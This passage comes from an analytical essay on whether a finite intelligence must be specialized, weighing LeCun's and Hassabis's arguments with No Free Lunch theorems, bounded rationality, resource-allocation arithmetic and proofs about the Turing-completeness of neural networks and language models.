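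These advantages are greatest where specializing gains little. MedGemma lost little general skill through its medical training, but in several tests it gained little medical skill either. That fits the recommender model, in which producers split into genres only if breadth is expensive enough. The same reasoning suggests that specialists can survive in jobs that need a small, cheap model, a different kind of input and output, or sources and a style of answer that one profession prefers. AlphaFold may be an example of the second, and OpenEvidence of the third.

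We can't tell how much competition contributed to any of this, because nobody can observe the same companies without rivals. A monopolist might have built the same general model to sell to everyone, in which case competition had little to do with the model's breadth. Or it might have left the model weak in some subjects because no rival was ahead in them. The pattern of catching up favors the second possibility, but that evidence also comes only from developers that were competing. Unlike the learners at the start of the simulations, the developers were never identical or independent of one another, and there are too few of them for chance differences to average out.

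## Must an intelligence with limited resources be specialized?

LeCun thinks that even if general models dominate the market, they only look general, as people do, because a finite system can do only a tiny share of all possible tasks. Several of his arguments, if they work, show that nothing is completely general, which Hassabis accepts. Showing that an intelligence does better with a few skills than with many also requires an assumption about how skill grows with resources, and LeCun and his co-authors mostly leave that assumption unstated.

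### Counting what a brain can't compute

In a 2019 podcast interview, excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, LeCun offered what he called a "quasi-mathematical demonstration". About a million nerve fibers run from each eye to the brain. Suppose each fiber is either active or inactive, so that the brain receives one of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible patterns. A yes-or-no visual task, such as deciding whether a face is present, assigns an answer to every pattern. Mathematicians call such a rule a Boolean function. With two possible answers for each pattern, the number of different tasks is

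$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

The transcript has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ here, which is the number of patterns, not functions, but the slip doesn't affect the argument. The visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these functions, so LeCun concluded that people are "ridiculously specialized".

In December 2025 he repeated the argument in a post on X and calculated an upper limit on the number of functions brains can compute. If a brain has $10^{14}$ synapses and 32 bits describe each one, then $3.2\times10^{15}$ bits describe the whole brain. There are therefore at most $2^{3.2\times10^{15}}$ different brains, and they can compute at most that many functions. The exponent in this number has 16 digits, while the exponent in the number of tasks has 301,030.

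The arithmetic is right, but no physical system could meet this standard. To be capable of every yes-or-no task on $n$ binary inputs, a system needs room for an arbitrary table of $2^n$ answers. The brain in LeCun's estimate, with $3.2\times10^{15}$ bits, has room for 51 inputs, enough for black-and-white pictures of 7 by 7 pixels. A computer with $10^{80}$ bits, about one for every atom in the observable universe, has room for 265 inputs, enough for pictures of 16 by 16 pixels. By this count, 400 terabytes of hard drives are as general as the brain, because they hold the same number of bits. The count measures storage, so a system with one skill can score the same as a system with thousands.

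*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) started from the same count but reached a different conclusion. A million-pixel picture in 256 shades could be any of $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ images, and an arbitrary rule for recognizing cats would need a separate probability for each. Yet networks with only thousands or millions of parameters recognize cats quite well. Lin and colleagues inferred that the functions people care about belong to a very small and simple class, and they attributed this to features of physics, such as the fact that things mostly affect what is near them. If each pixel depends directly only on its eight neighbors, there are about four million pairs to describe, which an ordinary network can handle.

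*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects that simple functions in physics don't explain why networks succeed at recognizing dogs, and that the more interesting question is how networks find the functions that work. This is a fair criticism of the explanation, but it doesn't rescue the counting argument. Small networks do recognize dogs, so that task must be in the small class for some reason.

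Nearly all the functions a brain fails to learn have no pattern. Fewer than two in $10^{30}$ have a description even 100 bits shorter than their full table of answers. With a typical function, changing one pixel flips the answer half the time, and knowing the correct answers for a billion pictures doesn't help predict the next one. Failing to learn such functions does not seem to be a form of narrowness.

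LeCun replied to this in the 2019 interview. Physicists describe a gas by its pressure and temperature and treat the untracked motion of its molecules as heat. That motion might have strong structure that people aren't wired to perceive, and functions that look random to people might likewise look orderly to another kind of mind. This can't be true of most functions, because only a tiny fraction can have short descriptions in any one language. But two languages can have short descriptions for different functions, so another mind could be suited to tasks that no human would notice, though so far this is only a possibility.

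LeCun's example of the scrambled nerve is better because it involves a task with plenty of structure. He imagined cutting an infant's optic nerve and reconnecting the fibers in a random but fixed order. The brain would still receive all the information, and about 18.5 million bits would be enough to list the new positions. But neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbors, and signals from points close together in the world would now arrive far apart. LeCun was sure that the child would never see as well as other people. Nobody has run this experiment, but if he is right, the brain's wiring has a built-in assumption about the world, and vision is worse when that assumption fails.

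Wiring designed for vision can also work on other kinds of data. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested convolutional networks, whose local wiring assumes that neighboring pixels are related. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a picture with one pixel per column, and trained small networks on the pictures. The networks predicted well even though neighboring pixels had no special relationship, but these tables were probably much easier to learn than scrambled images. A network that connects every input to every neuron would learn scrambled images as well as normal ones, but it usually learns normal images less efficiently than a convolutional network does.

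### Chess and other blind spots

LeCun's favorite everyday example is chess. The Decoder quotes him as saying that "we suck" at it because brains lack the speed and memory to search through many possible moves. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he points out that a $30 gadget can beat most people. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player in history, is good at chess only by human standards and bad at it by any objective standard.

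Hassabis answered that it is amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Carlsen has finite memory and limited time for each move, so nobody should expect him to play perfectly.

They are talking about different things. The gadget is good evidence that a specialist can beat a brain at one task with a tiny fraction of its resources, but poor evidence about the range of things a brain can learn. Most people can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, while the gadget can't learn anything else. Generality can't usefully mean being the best at every task, because a single better specialist would refute it.

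Hassabis's reply also has weaknesses. Many people developed chess and airliners over many generations, so these examples show the range of a civilization more directly than the range of one brain. The games people invent are also bound to be ones people can play, and we have no list of the games that human minds can't invent.

Goldfeder and colleagues say that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. They may well be right, but the feeling isn't evidence either way, since a mind with hardly any blind spots would feel general too. The limits people have discovered are better evidence. Some animals navigate by echo much better than any person, and computers calculate logarithm tables and solve integrals faster and more reliably than mathematicians. These cases show that human ability is uneven, and also that people can notice a gap and sometimes build a machine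 to fill it.

### No Free Lunch

LeCun told Manyika that there "can never be a completely general intelligence", and he gave the No Free Lunch theorems as the reason. David Wolpert published the first of these theorems in the 1990s. According to the theorems, every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen when its performance is averaged over all possible problems, with equal weight on each.

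Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, have a small example. An unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 becomes 4, 8 becomes 8 and 11 becomes 11, and has to predict what 0 becomes. The obvious guess is 0. But $19^{16}$ different rules fit the three observations, and exactly $19^{15}$ of them lead to each of the 19 possible answers. One such rule is

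$$x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

where only the remainder after division by 19 counts. It fits all three observations and turns 0 into 9. If every rule is equally likely, then every guess has a 1 in 19 chance of being right, and the cleverest learner does no better than a die with 19 sides.

The no free lunch theorem is only as relevant as its assumption that all problems are equally likely, which Wolpert doesn't endorse. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) uses that assumption to show what else a learner needs. Suppose one scientist chooses the method that did best on data held back for testing, and another chooses the method that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two do equally well on new cases. No scientist would follow the second strategy, so scientists must be assuming that the world isn't an even mixture of all possible problems.

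In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper version of the no-free-lunch theorem for programs that search for the best option. If the problems in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average only when the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling the values among the options always produces another problem in the set. A set of problems about finding the highest point in a mountain range doesn't meet this condition, because shuffling the heights would produce a field of random spikes instead of another mountain range. Igel and Toussaint think the sets of problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet it.

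Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems share a tendency to be simple. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. In most of the datasets they tested, they used trained networks to compress the correct labels to well below the size of the plain list, which would be practically impossible if the labels were random. They also found that learners are biased toward simplicity. GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and even untrained language models with random weights tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences. If real problems tend to be simple and learners are biased toward simplicity, one learner can do well on many different problems.

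A general learner can also choose among specialized methods. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone tested 100 million models on 20,000 examples and picked the best one, its error on new data would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the test. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

Wolpert would not accept this as a refutation. He warns that the distribution of real problems could be far from uniform and still favor some other learner, and that arguments from complexity just assume a different distribution. Ebtekar and colleagues add that simplicity depends on the language in which one writes the programs. They also prove that a learner can't get the missing assumption from experience, because if every sequence of problems is equally likely, the problems it has already solved give it no information about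 the next one. These arguments are logically correct, but they apply to a protein specialist as much as to a generalist, since both have to assume that the world has patterns. Given that assumption, the experiments by Goldblum and colleagues are evidence that current networks suit a wide range of real problems.

Solomonoff induction, a theoretical learner about as general as a learner can be, predicts by weighing every possible program, with more weight on shorter ones. Its total prediction loss, measured in bits, exceeds that of any computable specialist by at most roughly the length of the specialist's program. If a specialist's code contains 8 million bits of knowledge about proteins, the general learner could lose up to about 8 million bits more in total, which is large over a thousand predictions but negligible over a trillion. Ebtekar and colleagues note how large this extra loss can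 be when the specialist has a lot of background information, and they propose giving the general learner the same information.

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, because it has to consider programs that never finish. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) shows that computation remains an obstacle even when the length of the programs is limited. The amount of data needed to learn any program up to a given length is only proportional to that length, but finding the right program efficiently in every case would require P = NP. This would mean that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, which most computer scientists expect to be false. Limited computation is therefore a better reason than No Free Lunch to doubt that a perfectly general learner could exist.

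None of this settles how broad a practical system can be. As *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) points out, the theorem doesn't specify which architectures have which disadvantages on which kinds of problem. Nobody can use it to work out whether one model can be good at both medicine and law.

### Proteins and laundry

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite No Free Lunch, but restate it as an argument about energy. A system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks can give almost none to each, so a system that concentrates on a finite set will outperform it. This argument works only if every task needs its own share of energy. A child who learns to add, for example, can solve infinitely many sums with one method. Also, hardly anyone trying to build AGI has infinitely many unrelated tasks in mind.

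Their argument from planning is more substantial. Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and in the worst case the computation required quickly becomes infeasible as the problem grows. LeCun gave Manyika the example of the traveling salesman, who wants the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about $6\times10^{16}$ possible routes. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an agent can avoid this growth in computation by restricting itself to certain environments and goals and exploiting their structure.

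The traveling salesman problem is already narrow, and specializing in it doesn't eliminate the worst case. Programs solve many large examples in practice because those examples have structure that the programs can exploit. A general system that recognizes the type of problem can use the same shortcuts or run the same program. The difficulty of planning is therefore a better reason to look for structure than to handle only one kind of problem.

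The remaining argument is about negative transfer, where training on one task makes a model worse at another. The network may have too little capacity for both tasks, or the tasks may require opposite changes to the same parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on one task can also improve performance on another when the two share a common structure. Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. They conclude that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry is unlikely to beat a specialist at either task, unless it specializes internally, for example by routing each task to a different part of the model.

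That exception weakens the claim considerably. An engineer could join a protein model to a laundry model with a switch, and the combined system would match both specialists. It would need the storage of both, so the claim has to be about systems with equal resources. With that restriction, the claim is probably right for two tasks with so little in common, but concentrating on one task still isn't necessarily the better use of the resources.

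### When a fixed budget favors specialists

Suppose a system divides one unit of capacity among four equally common tasks, and its performance on each task is $b^p$, where $b$ is the capacity it gives that task. If it spreads its capacity evenly, its average performance is $(1/4)^p$. If it puts everything into one task, it scores 1 on that task and 0 on the others, for an average of 1/4.

| Performance with capacity $b$ | Average with an even spread | Average with everything on one task |
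|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{b}$ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $b$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $b^2$ | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

Every row has the same budget. Spreading it across tasks works better when returns diminish, meaning that the first bit of capacity devoted to a task achieves the most, while concentrating it works better when returns increase. Limited resources therefore force a system to specialize only if returns increase.

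In all three rows, the specialist also beats the generalist at the specialist's own task, scoring 1 against 0.5 or less. So Goldfeder and colleagues can be right about proteins and laundry even in the first row, where a generalist gets twice as much out of the same capacity. AlphaFold is evidence mainly that a specialist is better at its specialty, which doesn't imply that a limited system should specialize.

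Real tasks probably have returns of both kinds. Language models' prediction errors fall more and more slowly as the models grow, which looks like the first row. But if a job has ten steps that must all go right, a system that gets each step right half the time finishes about one job in a thousand. At 90% per step it finishes 35%, and at 99% it finishes 90%. Early improvements barely raise the completion rate, while later ones raise it a lot, so a system that spreads its capacity thinly across jobs like these can fail at nearly all of them. If each task needs half a unit of capacity before the system can do it at all, the best plan is to learn two of the four tasks and ignore the rest.

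The best degree of specialization also depends on how uneven the demand for the tasks is. If returns diminish as in the first row, but one task makes up 70% of what the system has to do and the others 10% each, the best division puts about 94% of the capacity into the common task and about 2% into each of the others, for a Specialization Index of about 0.80. Hassabis's concession about finite systems covers this kind of tuning to the tasks a system faces.

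The calculation so far assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. Suppose instead that the system can put capacity into a common foundation, such as the ability to read, and that each unit of it counts as $t$ units on every task. If all the capacity goes into the foundation and returns are $b^2$, average performance is $t^2$. This exceeds the specialist's 0.25 whenever $t$ is more than a half, so with enough overlap a generalist does better even under the returns that favored concentration.

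Interference has the opposite effect. In the first row, suppose every unit of capacity on one task destroys a quarter of a unit on each of the others. Spreading capacity evenly then averages 0.25, no better than putting it all into one task, while splitting it equally between two or three tasks averages about 0.31. Strong interference can therefore favor specializing in a few tasks rather than in just one.

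### Limits on each decision-maker

The theory of bounded rationality deals with decision-makers that can't afford to work out the best possible choice. In *Specialization in Hierarchical Learning Systems*, Hihn and Braun (2020) use a version in which the scarce resource is information. A decision-maker starts with a habit, a fixed probability $p(y)$ for each action $y$. When it sees a situation $x$, it can shift to new probabilities $p(y|x)$, and a bigger shift takes more processing. It maximizes

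$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\big]$$

where $U$ is the reward, $D_{KL}$ measures the size of the shift, and $\beta$ sets how cheap processing is. With a very large $\beta$, the decision-maker always picks the best action. With $\beta$ near zero, it follows its habit whatever the situation.

Hihn and Braun then put several such decision-makers, which they call experts, under a selector that chooses one of them for each situation. The system maximizes

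$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \frac{1}{\beta_1}I(X;M) - \frac{1}{\beta_2}I(X;Y|M)$$

Here $I(X;M)$ is the information the selector uses to choose an expert $M$, and $I(X;Y|M)$ is the information the expert uses to choose an action.

For example, suppose four equally common situations each call for a different action. A single decision-maker has to process two bits every time. With two experts, the selector uses one bit to choose between them, and the chosen expert processes the other. With four, the selector uses both bits, and each expert always takes the same action, so it doesn't need to process any information. The total is two bits in all three cases, so specialists save resources only if the selector uses fewer resources per bit than the experts do. If the experts use fewer, there is no reason to have more than one.

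Hihn and Braun used linear experts, each of which could draw only one straight boundary between two classes of points. On two artificial datasets, Circles and Blobs, a single expert did no better than chance, and accuracy rose as they added experts that specialized in different regions. On a third, Half Moons, one expert did reasonably well alone and more experts hardly helped. Although the experts were equally limited on all three datasets, they needed to divide the work only where the task was too complex for one of them.

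The system also didn't use every expert it had. When the data formed four clusters and eight experts were available, the selector used four. In another test, the system had five experts for swinging up and balancing a double pendulum. It settled on three, which pushed left, pushed right or applied no force, and it eventually caught up with a more flexible network that had no such limit. But the selector could only partly make up for weak experts. When each expert could process very little, it could cover only a small part of the task, and choosing the right one became too hard.

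Here, limited resources clearly produced specialists. But this case counts somewhat against the claim that an intelligence has to be narrow, because the specialists are parts of a system that handles the whole task. In Béna and Goodman's experiments, small network modules specialized for a similar reason. They specialized more when one module received digits and the other letters, presumably because less of what one module learned was useful to the other.

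Even when tasks are unrelated, a network doesn't always use separate units for them. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, networks had to remember two independent streams of information. Individual units responded to both streams unless the researchers penalized shared information between two groups of units.

### Does breadth pay for itself?

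Whether overlap or interference dominates is an empirical question, and recent experiments give mixed evidence. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) reports that networks sometimes had to train on a broad range of data to learn a narrow skill. This happened when learning easier skills prepared the network for harder ones. In attempts to extract narrow models from broad ones, the study also found that a skill often wasn't confined to parts of the network that could be kept while the rest was removed. The evidence on training breadth comes from an artificial task, so it shows that broad training can be worthwhile but not how often it is.

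*Economy of Minds* (2026) reports a problem similar to interference in a case study of AI agents competing in a simulated economy. A program called a mutator rewrote the agents' instructions in response to feedback. Agents with narrow roles kept making the same kinds of mistake, so the mutator could correct them with specific rules. The generalist agent made many unrelated mistakes, and each correction tended to add another general warning. Its instructions grew longer and more cautious, but it did not become more competitive.

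That is a single case, and the interference occurred in a page of written instructions. A large network has much more room to keep lessons separate. MedGemma lost little general skill through its medical training, which suggests that interference was weak there. Its small medical gains in several tests may mean that the general model's training had already included much of the same material.

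## Does Turing-completeness make an intelligence general?

Hassabis's reply to LeCun is about what a system could learn given enough time, memory and data, so limits on those resources are not an objection to it. The reply relies on the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936.

### One machine that can imitate the others

A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table lists what to write, which way to move the head and which state to enter next.

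Two rules are enough for a Turing machine to add 1 to a binary number. The head starts at the right-hand digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Starting from 1011 (eleven), the machine changes the last two digits to 0 and the next one to 1, which gives 1100 (twelve). The same rules work on a number with a million digits because the number is stored on the tape, so the table of rules doesn't have to grow.

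That machine can do only one thing. Turing also described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other Turing machine. Its tape holds the data and the other machine's rules, written as a list of instructions that the universal machine carries out one by one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the universal machine is a bare logical model of almost every modern digital computer. A universal machine can be very simple. The one used in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) has 15 states and two symbols, so its table has at most 30 entries.

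"Anything computable" means anything that some Turing machine can compute, which leaves out some clearly defined tasks. For example, no Turing machine can determine, for every formula in a standard system of logic, whether it is provable.

### The argument in steps

Hassabis argues that brains and AI foundation models could, in theory, learn anything computable because they are approximate Turing machines. He considers this the point of calling a system general.

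This is also how he distinguishes general from universal intelligence. Universal intelligence measures how well an agent performs, while generality in his sense requires only that it could eventually succeed, however long that takes. Someone who would need ten thousand years to master a game would still meet his standard for generality, despite scoring poorly on universal intelligence.

### A clerk with paper

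Turing modeled his machine on a "computer", which in 1936 meant a person who did calculations by hand, often following fixed instructions. He compared such a person to a machine with a finite number of conditions, on the grounds that human memory is limited. The person corresponds to the machine's head and table of instructions, and the paper corresponds to the tape.

Hassabis's premise is clearly true of a person with an unlimited supply of paper. Anyone who can follow the universal machine's 30 rules can, in principle, compute anything computable. But a brain without paper corresponds only to the finite part of the machine. It stores a great deal, but people can't write and erase memories as reliably as marks on a page, and most can't multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads. Hassabis's qualifier "approximate" allows for some of these limits, since people call a laptop a universal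 computer even though its memory is finite too.

The clerk also doesn't have to understand anything, which is a bigger problem for the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the methods the clerk follows as demanding "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity" from the person carrying them out. A patient clerk could run a language model by hand. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token, so at one per second each token would take more than 6,000 years. The clerk would eventually write a sensible answer, possibly in a language they can't read. Turing's analysis therefore shows that people can follow any program, but it doesn't show that they can come up with one.

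### Where networks get unlimited memory

*On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) proves that a recurrent network, whose processors feed their outputs back into one another, can do everything a universal Turing machine can with only about 1,000 processors. Turing-completeness requires unlimited memory, which a fixed number of processors can provide because the digits of a processor's output can serve as the tape. For instance, 0.1011 can store the symbols 1, 0, 1 and 1, and simple arithmetic adds or removes a digit at the front.

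A tape with a million symbols then requires a number exact to a million digits. On a computer that uses 32 bits per number, 1,000 processors can hold only 32,000 bits between them. Brain cells are surely too noisy for such exact arithmetic, so the proof is weak evidence about brains.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can use text as memory because they read what they have already written. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that a transformer of fixed size can imitate any Turing machine, with the program supplied in the prompt. Only the context window, the stretch of text the model can read at once, has to grow, in proportion to the memory the task needs. But the proof, like many earlier ones, simplifies how a transformer weighs earlier tokens. Its transformer attends only to the tokens with the highest score, instead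 of using softmax, the smooth weighting in real models.

*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) removed that simplification. But according to Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, the transformer then takes exponentially more steps than the machine it simulates. Brösamle and Eckstein's own version avoids the slowdown by using a network whose depth and width grow with the length of the computation, but only logarithmically. They calculate that a common 16-bit number format would be precise enough for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens.

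Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that a proof in which the model or its window grows describes a family of models, while people use one model with one window. When the text no longer fits, some other program has to choose what the model reads next. Cui and colleagues show that this choice determines what the system as a whole can compute:

| What happens when the text outgrows the window | What the system can compute |
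|---|---|
| The model replaces older text with a short summary | At most, tasks that need a fixed amount of memory, however long the input |
| The window moves along the text, dropping one token and adding one at each step | Tasks that need memory in proportion to the length of the input |
| The model can write to an outside memory and read from it | Anything computable |

A system that relies on summaries can't even check whether two strings are identical if the strings can be any length. In the middle row, the text never gets longer than the input, because each step removes a token for every one it adds. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* avoids this limit by letting the model add up to two tokens per step, so the text can grow.

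The bottom row is the easiest to achieve with an existing model. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM to an external memory and had it simulate a 15-state universal Turing machine without changing the model's weights. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) showed that a model can do the same without a separate memory if its output can grow without limit.

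*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proved that a single transformer with limited precision can't evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if it writes out its reasoning. It also proved that transformers with a memory and simple tools for moving text can imitate any Turing machine.

They tested three language models on arithmetic problems with up to 30 operations. In one version, the model answered in a single response. In the other, it chose and carried out one operation at a time, while a simple program stored the intermediate results. Working one operation at a time was 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate on the longest problems. On short ones it was sometimes no better or even worse, because every extra step was another chance to make a mistake.

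Hassabis's premise therefore holds for a person with paper and for a language model with somewhere to store text, but some of the universality comes from the paper or the storage.

### From computing to learning

The argument's next step, from computing a function to learning it, doesn't follow. A system can compute a function if it gives the right answers once it has the right program. It can represent the function if some setting of its weights would give the right answers. To learn the function, it has to find such a program or setting from examples, and to learn it in practice, it has to do so with the data and computing time available.

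The universal machine with 30 table entries can compute everything computable, yet it learns nothing. It can add if its tape contains a program for addition, but if the tape contains only a million worked sums, it has no way to find the pattern in them, and its table is the same afterward. Someone could load a learning program, but how well the machine learns would then depend on that program, and knowing that the machine is universal doesn't help anyone choose a good one.

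Lewandowski and colleagues found much the same with language models. They used 1,857 rules that together imitate this universal machine, each of which turns two symbols into one or two others. With a suitable prompt, an existing Llama 4 model followed every rule correctly. They then took networks with random weights, kept the weights fixed, and trained only a codebook that translated the symbols into inputs for the network and its outputs back into symbols. Above a minimum size, these networks also followed every rule, though the codebook may have done some of the work.

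Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a language model easier to program but isn't what makes it universal. If universality were enough for generality, an untrained network would be as general as the best model available. Hassabis could answer that he meant the architecture, and that training could turn the untrained network into a good model. That is reasonable, but his case would then rest on how well training works, which the theory of Turing machines doesn't cover.

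The claim that a system could learn anything computable is also false if taken literally. For any learning program that always predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, there is a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of the program's prediction. A short program can generate this sequence by running the learner and flipping its answers, so the sequence is computable. But the learner gets every digit wrong, however much data it sees. A better learner would fail in the same way on a different sequence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963.

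Nobody needs to predict a sequence designed to defeat them, so this is a small defect, and a limit on running time fixes it. Suppose a learner considers every program of up to 800 bits, or about 100 characters, and allows each one a trillion steps per prediction. It predicts whatever most of the programs predict, then discards every program that turns out to be wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining programs, so if the right one is on the list, the learner makes at most about 800 mistakes. Within those limits it can learn anything, but it has to run about $10^{241}$ programs. Li and Wang point out that a transformer could run a related method, Levin's universal search. This method is as fast as the best possible algorithm up to a constant factor, but that factor can be just as enormous.

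Many tasks have shortcuts, but some probably don't. A standard cipher scrambles blocks of 128 bits with a secret key that is also 128 bits long. A computer with the key does this almost instantly, and a network could represent the function with the key built into its weights. For a learner without the key, two examples of a block and its scrambled version are almost certainly enough data to identify it. The learner could find it by trying every possible key, but there are about $3.4\times10^{38}$ of them, and at a billion billion per second this would take about 11 trillion years.

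Cryptographers believe that nobody can do much better. They can't prove it, and a proof for ciphers of this kind in general would also show that P is not equal to NP. If they are right, some functions are easy to compute and represent but practically impossible to learn from examples. In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that, under similar assumptions, even some finite automata, which are machines with no tape, are hard to learn from random examples.

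Those functions are hard for any practical learner. A transformer can also fail on easier tasks because of its design or training. Brösamle and Eckstein note that transformers are hard to train on tasks that finite automata can do, even though transformers can represent the solutions. Jiang and colleagues proved that their softmax transformers can learn to handle inputs longer than those in training, but the proof assumes an idealized training procedure that is given the intermediate steps for every input up to some length.

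They also trained small transformers on five arithmetic tasks, such as recognizing prime numbers, with inputs of up to 100 symbols. With numbers in binary and extra information about the relative positions of symbols, the networks scored 100% on inputs of up to 300 symbols. Without that information, they scored between 64% and 95% on inputs of the length they had trained on and at most 0.4% on longer ones, so a small design choice determined whether the networks learned a general method.

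### Universal explainers

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch makes the related but more ambitious claim that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that any other being could understand. Another mind might be faster or have a better memory, but he argues that people can make up for both with technology. Deutsch thinks that computers become universal in a jump, with no half-universal stage, and that the same is true of explainers.

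Deutsch doesn't infer this from Turing-completeness alone. Every laptop is Turing-complete, but he doesn't think laptops explain anything, because they lack the right program and nobody knows how to write it. His view therefore avoids the objection about random networks, but it depends on the further assumption that people's way of inventing explanations has no permanent blind spots.

The clerk is a problem for this assumption. With enough time and paper, the clerk could work through an alien's thoughts step by step and reach the alien's conclusions without understanding any of them, so extra speed and memory don't guarantee understanding. Deutsch replies that believing in things people could never understand means believing that the world is partly inexplicable, which he considers no better than believing in the supernatural. That doesn't seem right, because something could have an explanation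 that another mind would find easily but people would never think of. The history of science is good evidence that people can explain a very wide range of things, but it can't include the explanations that nobody has found.

### Slivers and libraries

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Turing-completeness is beside the point. They say it isn't obvious that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, and that even if they are, real limits leave people able to solve only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

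One reply is that people rarely rely on their brains alone. Writing and computers add memory, and working in groups adds attention. Culture saves time, because each generation can start from what earlier ones learned. An engineer designing a wing doesn't have to rediscover calculus first, and no engineer has to remember the whole design of an airliner.

This help hardly matters when measured against LeCun's count of all possible functions, but it matters a great deal for tasks with some pattern, because the obstacle is often too little storage or a long series of steps. The arithmetic experiment by Qiao and colleagues is a small example. The same models became much more reliable on long problems once another program kept track of the intermediate results.

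But outside help also makes it harder to say what is general. Cui and colleagues point out that a system that can run Python programs is Turing-complete whatever model is inside it. A poor model with this tool would be as universal as an excellent one but would still write useless programs. The tool can run any program, but someone or something has to find the right one, and that takes learning or invention. Libraries have the same limitation, since a reader has to be able to learn from the books.

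Hassabis is right that, given enough outside memory, a person or a language model could in principle perform any computable task, so nobody can rule out such a task in advance by saying they are the wrong kind of machine for it. But the same is true of the clerk, the laptop and the random network, and Turing-completeness doesn't separate someone who learns a new game in an afternoon from someone who would need a thousand years. We need experiments to find out how quickly and broadly a system learns. Even Hassabis's own examples, science and the Boeing 747, are impressive because people managed them in a few thousand years.

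## What would follow for the debate if competition does produce specialists?

If a better experiment than NichePopulation showed that competition reliably turns identical learners into specialists, the result could support both LeCun and Hassabis. Li comes close to saying that it would prove LeCun right, arguing that specialization "emerges inevitably from competition", which suggests that all intelligent systems with limited resources tend to specialize. But Li also argues that specialization emerges from general systems, which would help Hassabis because it means the specialists started out general.

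### From a population to its members

To be a universal property of limited systems, specialization would have to occur in every such system, with or without rivals. But Li says specialization needs three conditions: the environment must vary, different methods must work best in different conditions, and the learners must compete for limited rewards. If learners specialize only under those conditions, specialization depends at least as much on the competition as on the learners themselves.

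"Limited" also means different things in the two arguments. Li limits the rewards, while LeCun's argument is about limits on memory, time and attention. Either kind of limit can exist without the other, so evidence about one is not evidence about the other. For example, a learner with endless memory can still lose a winner-take-all contest.

A population experiment could support the claim that specialists emerge from general systems. It would need learners that could each handle every niche at the start but handle different niches at the end. Li credits the learners in Proposition 1 with "general-purpose capabilities". That overstates what the experiment used, since each learner only chose among five ready-made methods under a few labeled conditions. But someone could repeat the experiment with much more capable learners.

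If competition makes general learners specialize too, then seeing a learner specialize is weaker evidence that it isn't general. Suppose a learner has an even chance of being general, and a narrow learner would be sure to specialize under competition. If a general learner would specialize 90% of the time, seeing the learner specialize lowers the chance that it is general only from 50% to 47%. If a general learner would specialize just 10% of the time, the chance falls to 9%.

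### Why able generalists divide the work

Comparative advantage is economists' standard explanation for why capable people do only one job. David Ricardo published the idea in 1817 to explain trade between countries.

Suppose A can do 10 proofs or 10 programs in a day, while B can do 2 proofs or 8 programs. If both split their time evenly, together they produce 6 proofs and 9 programs. If B only writes programs and A spends 80% of the day on proofs, they produce 8 proofs and 10 programs. They get more of each, even though A is better than B at both tasks, because B gives up only a quarter of a proof to write a program, while A gives up a whole proof.

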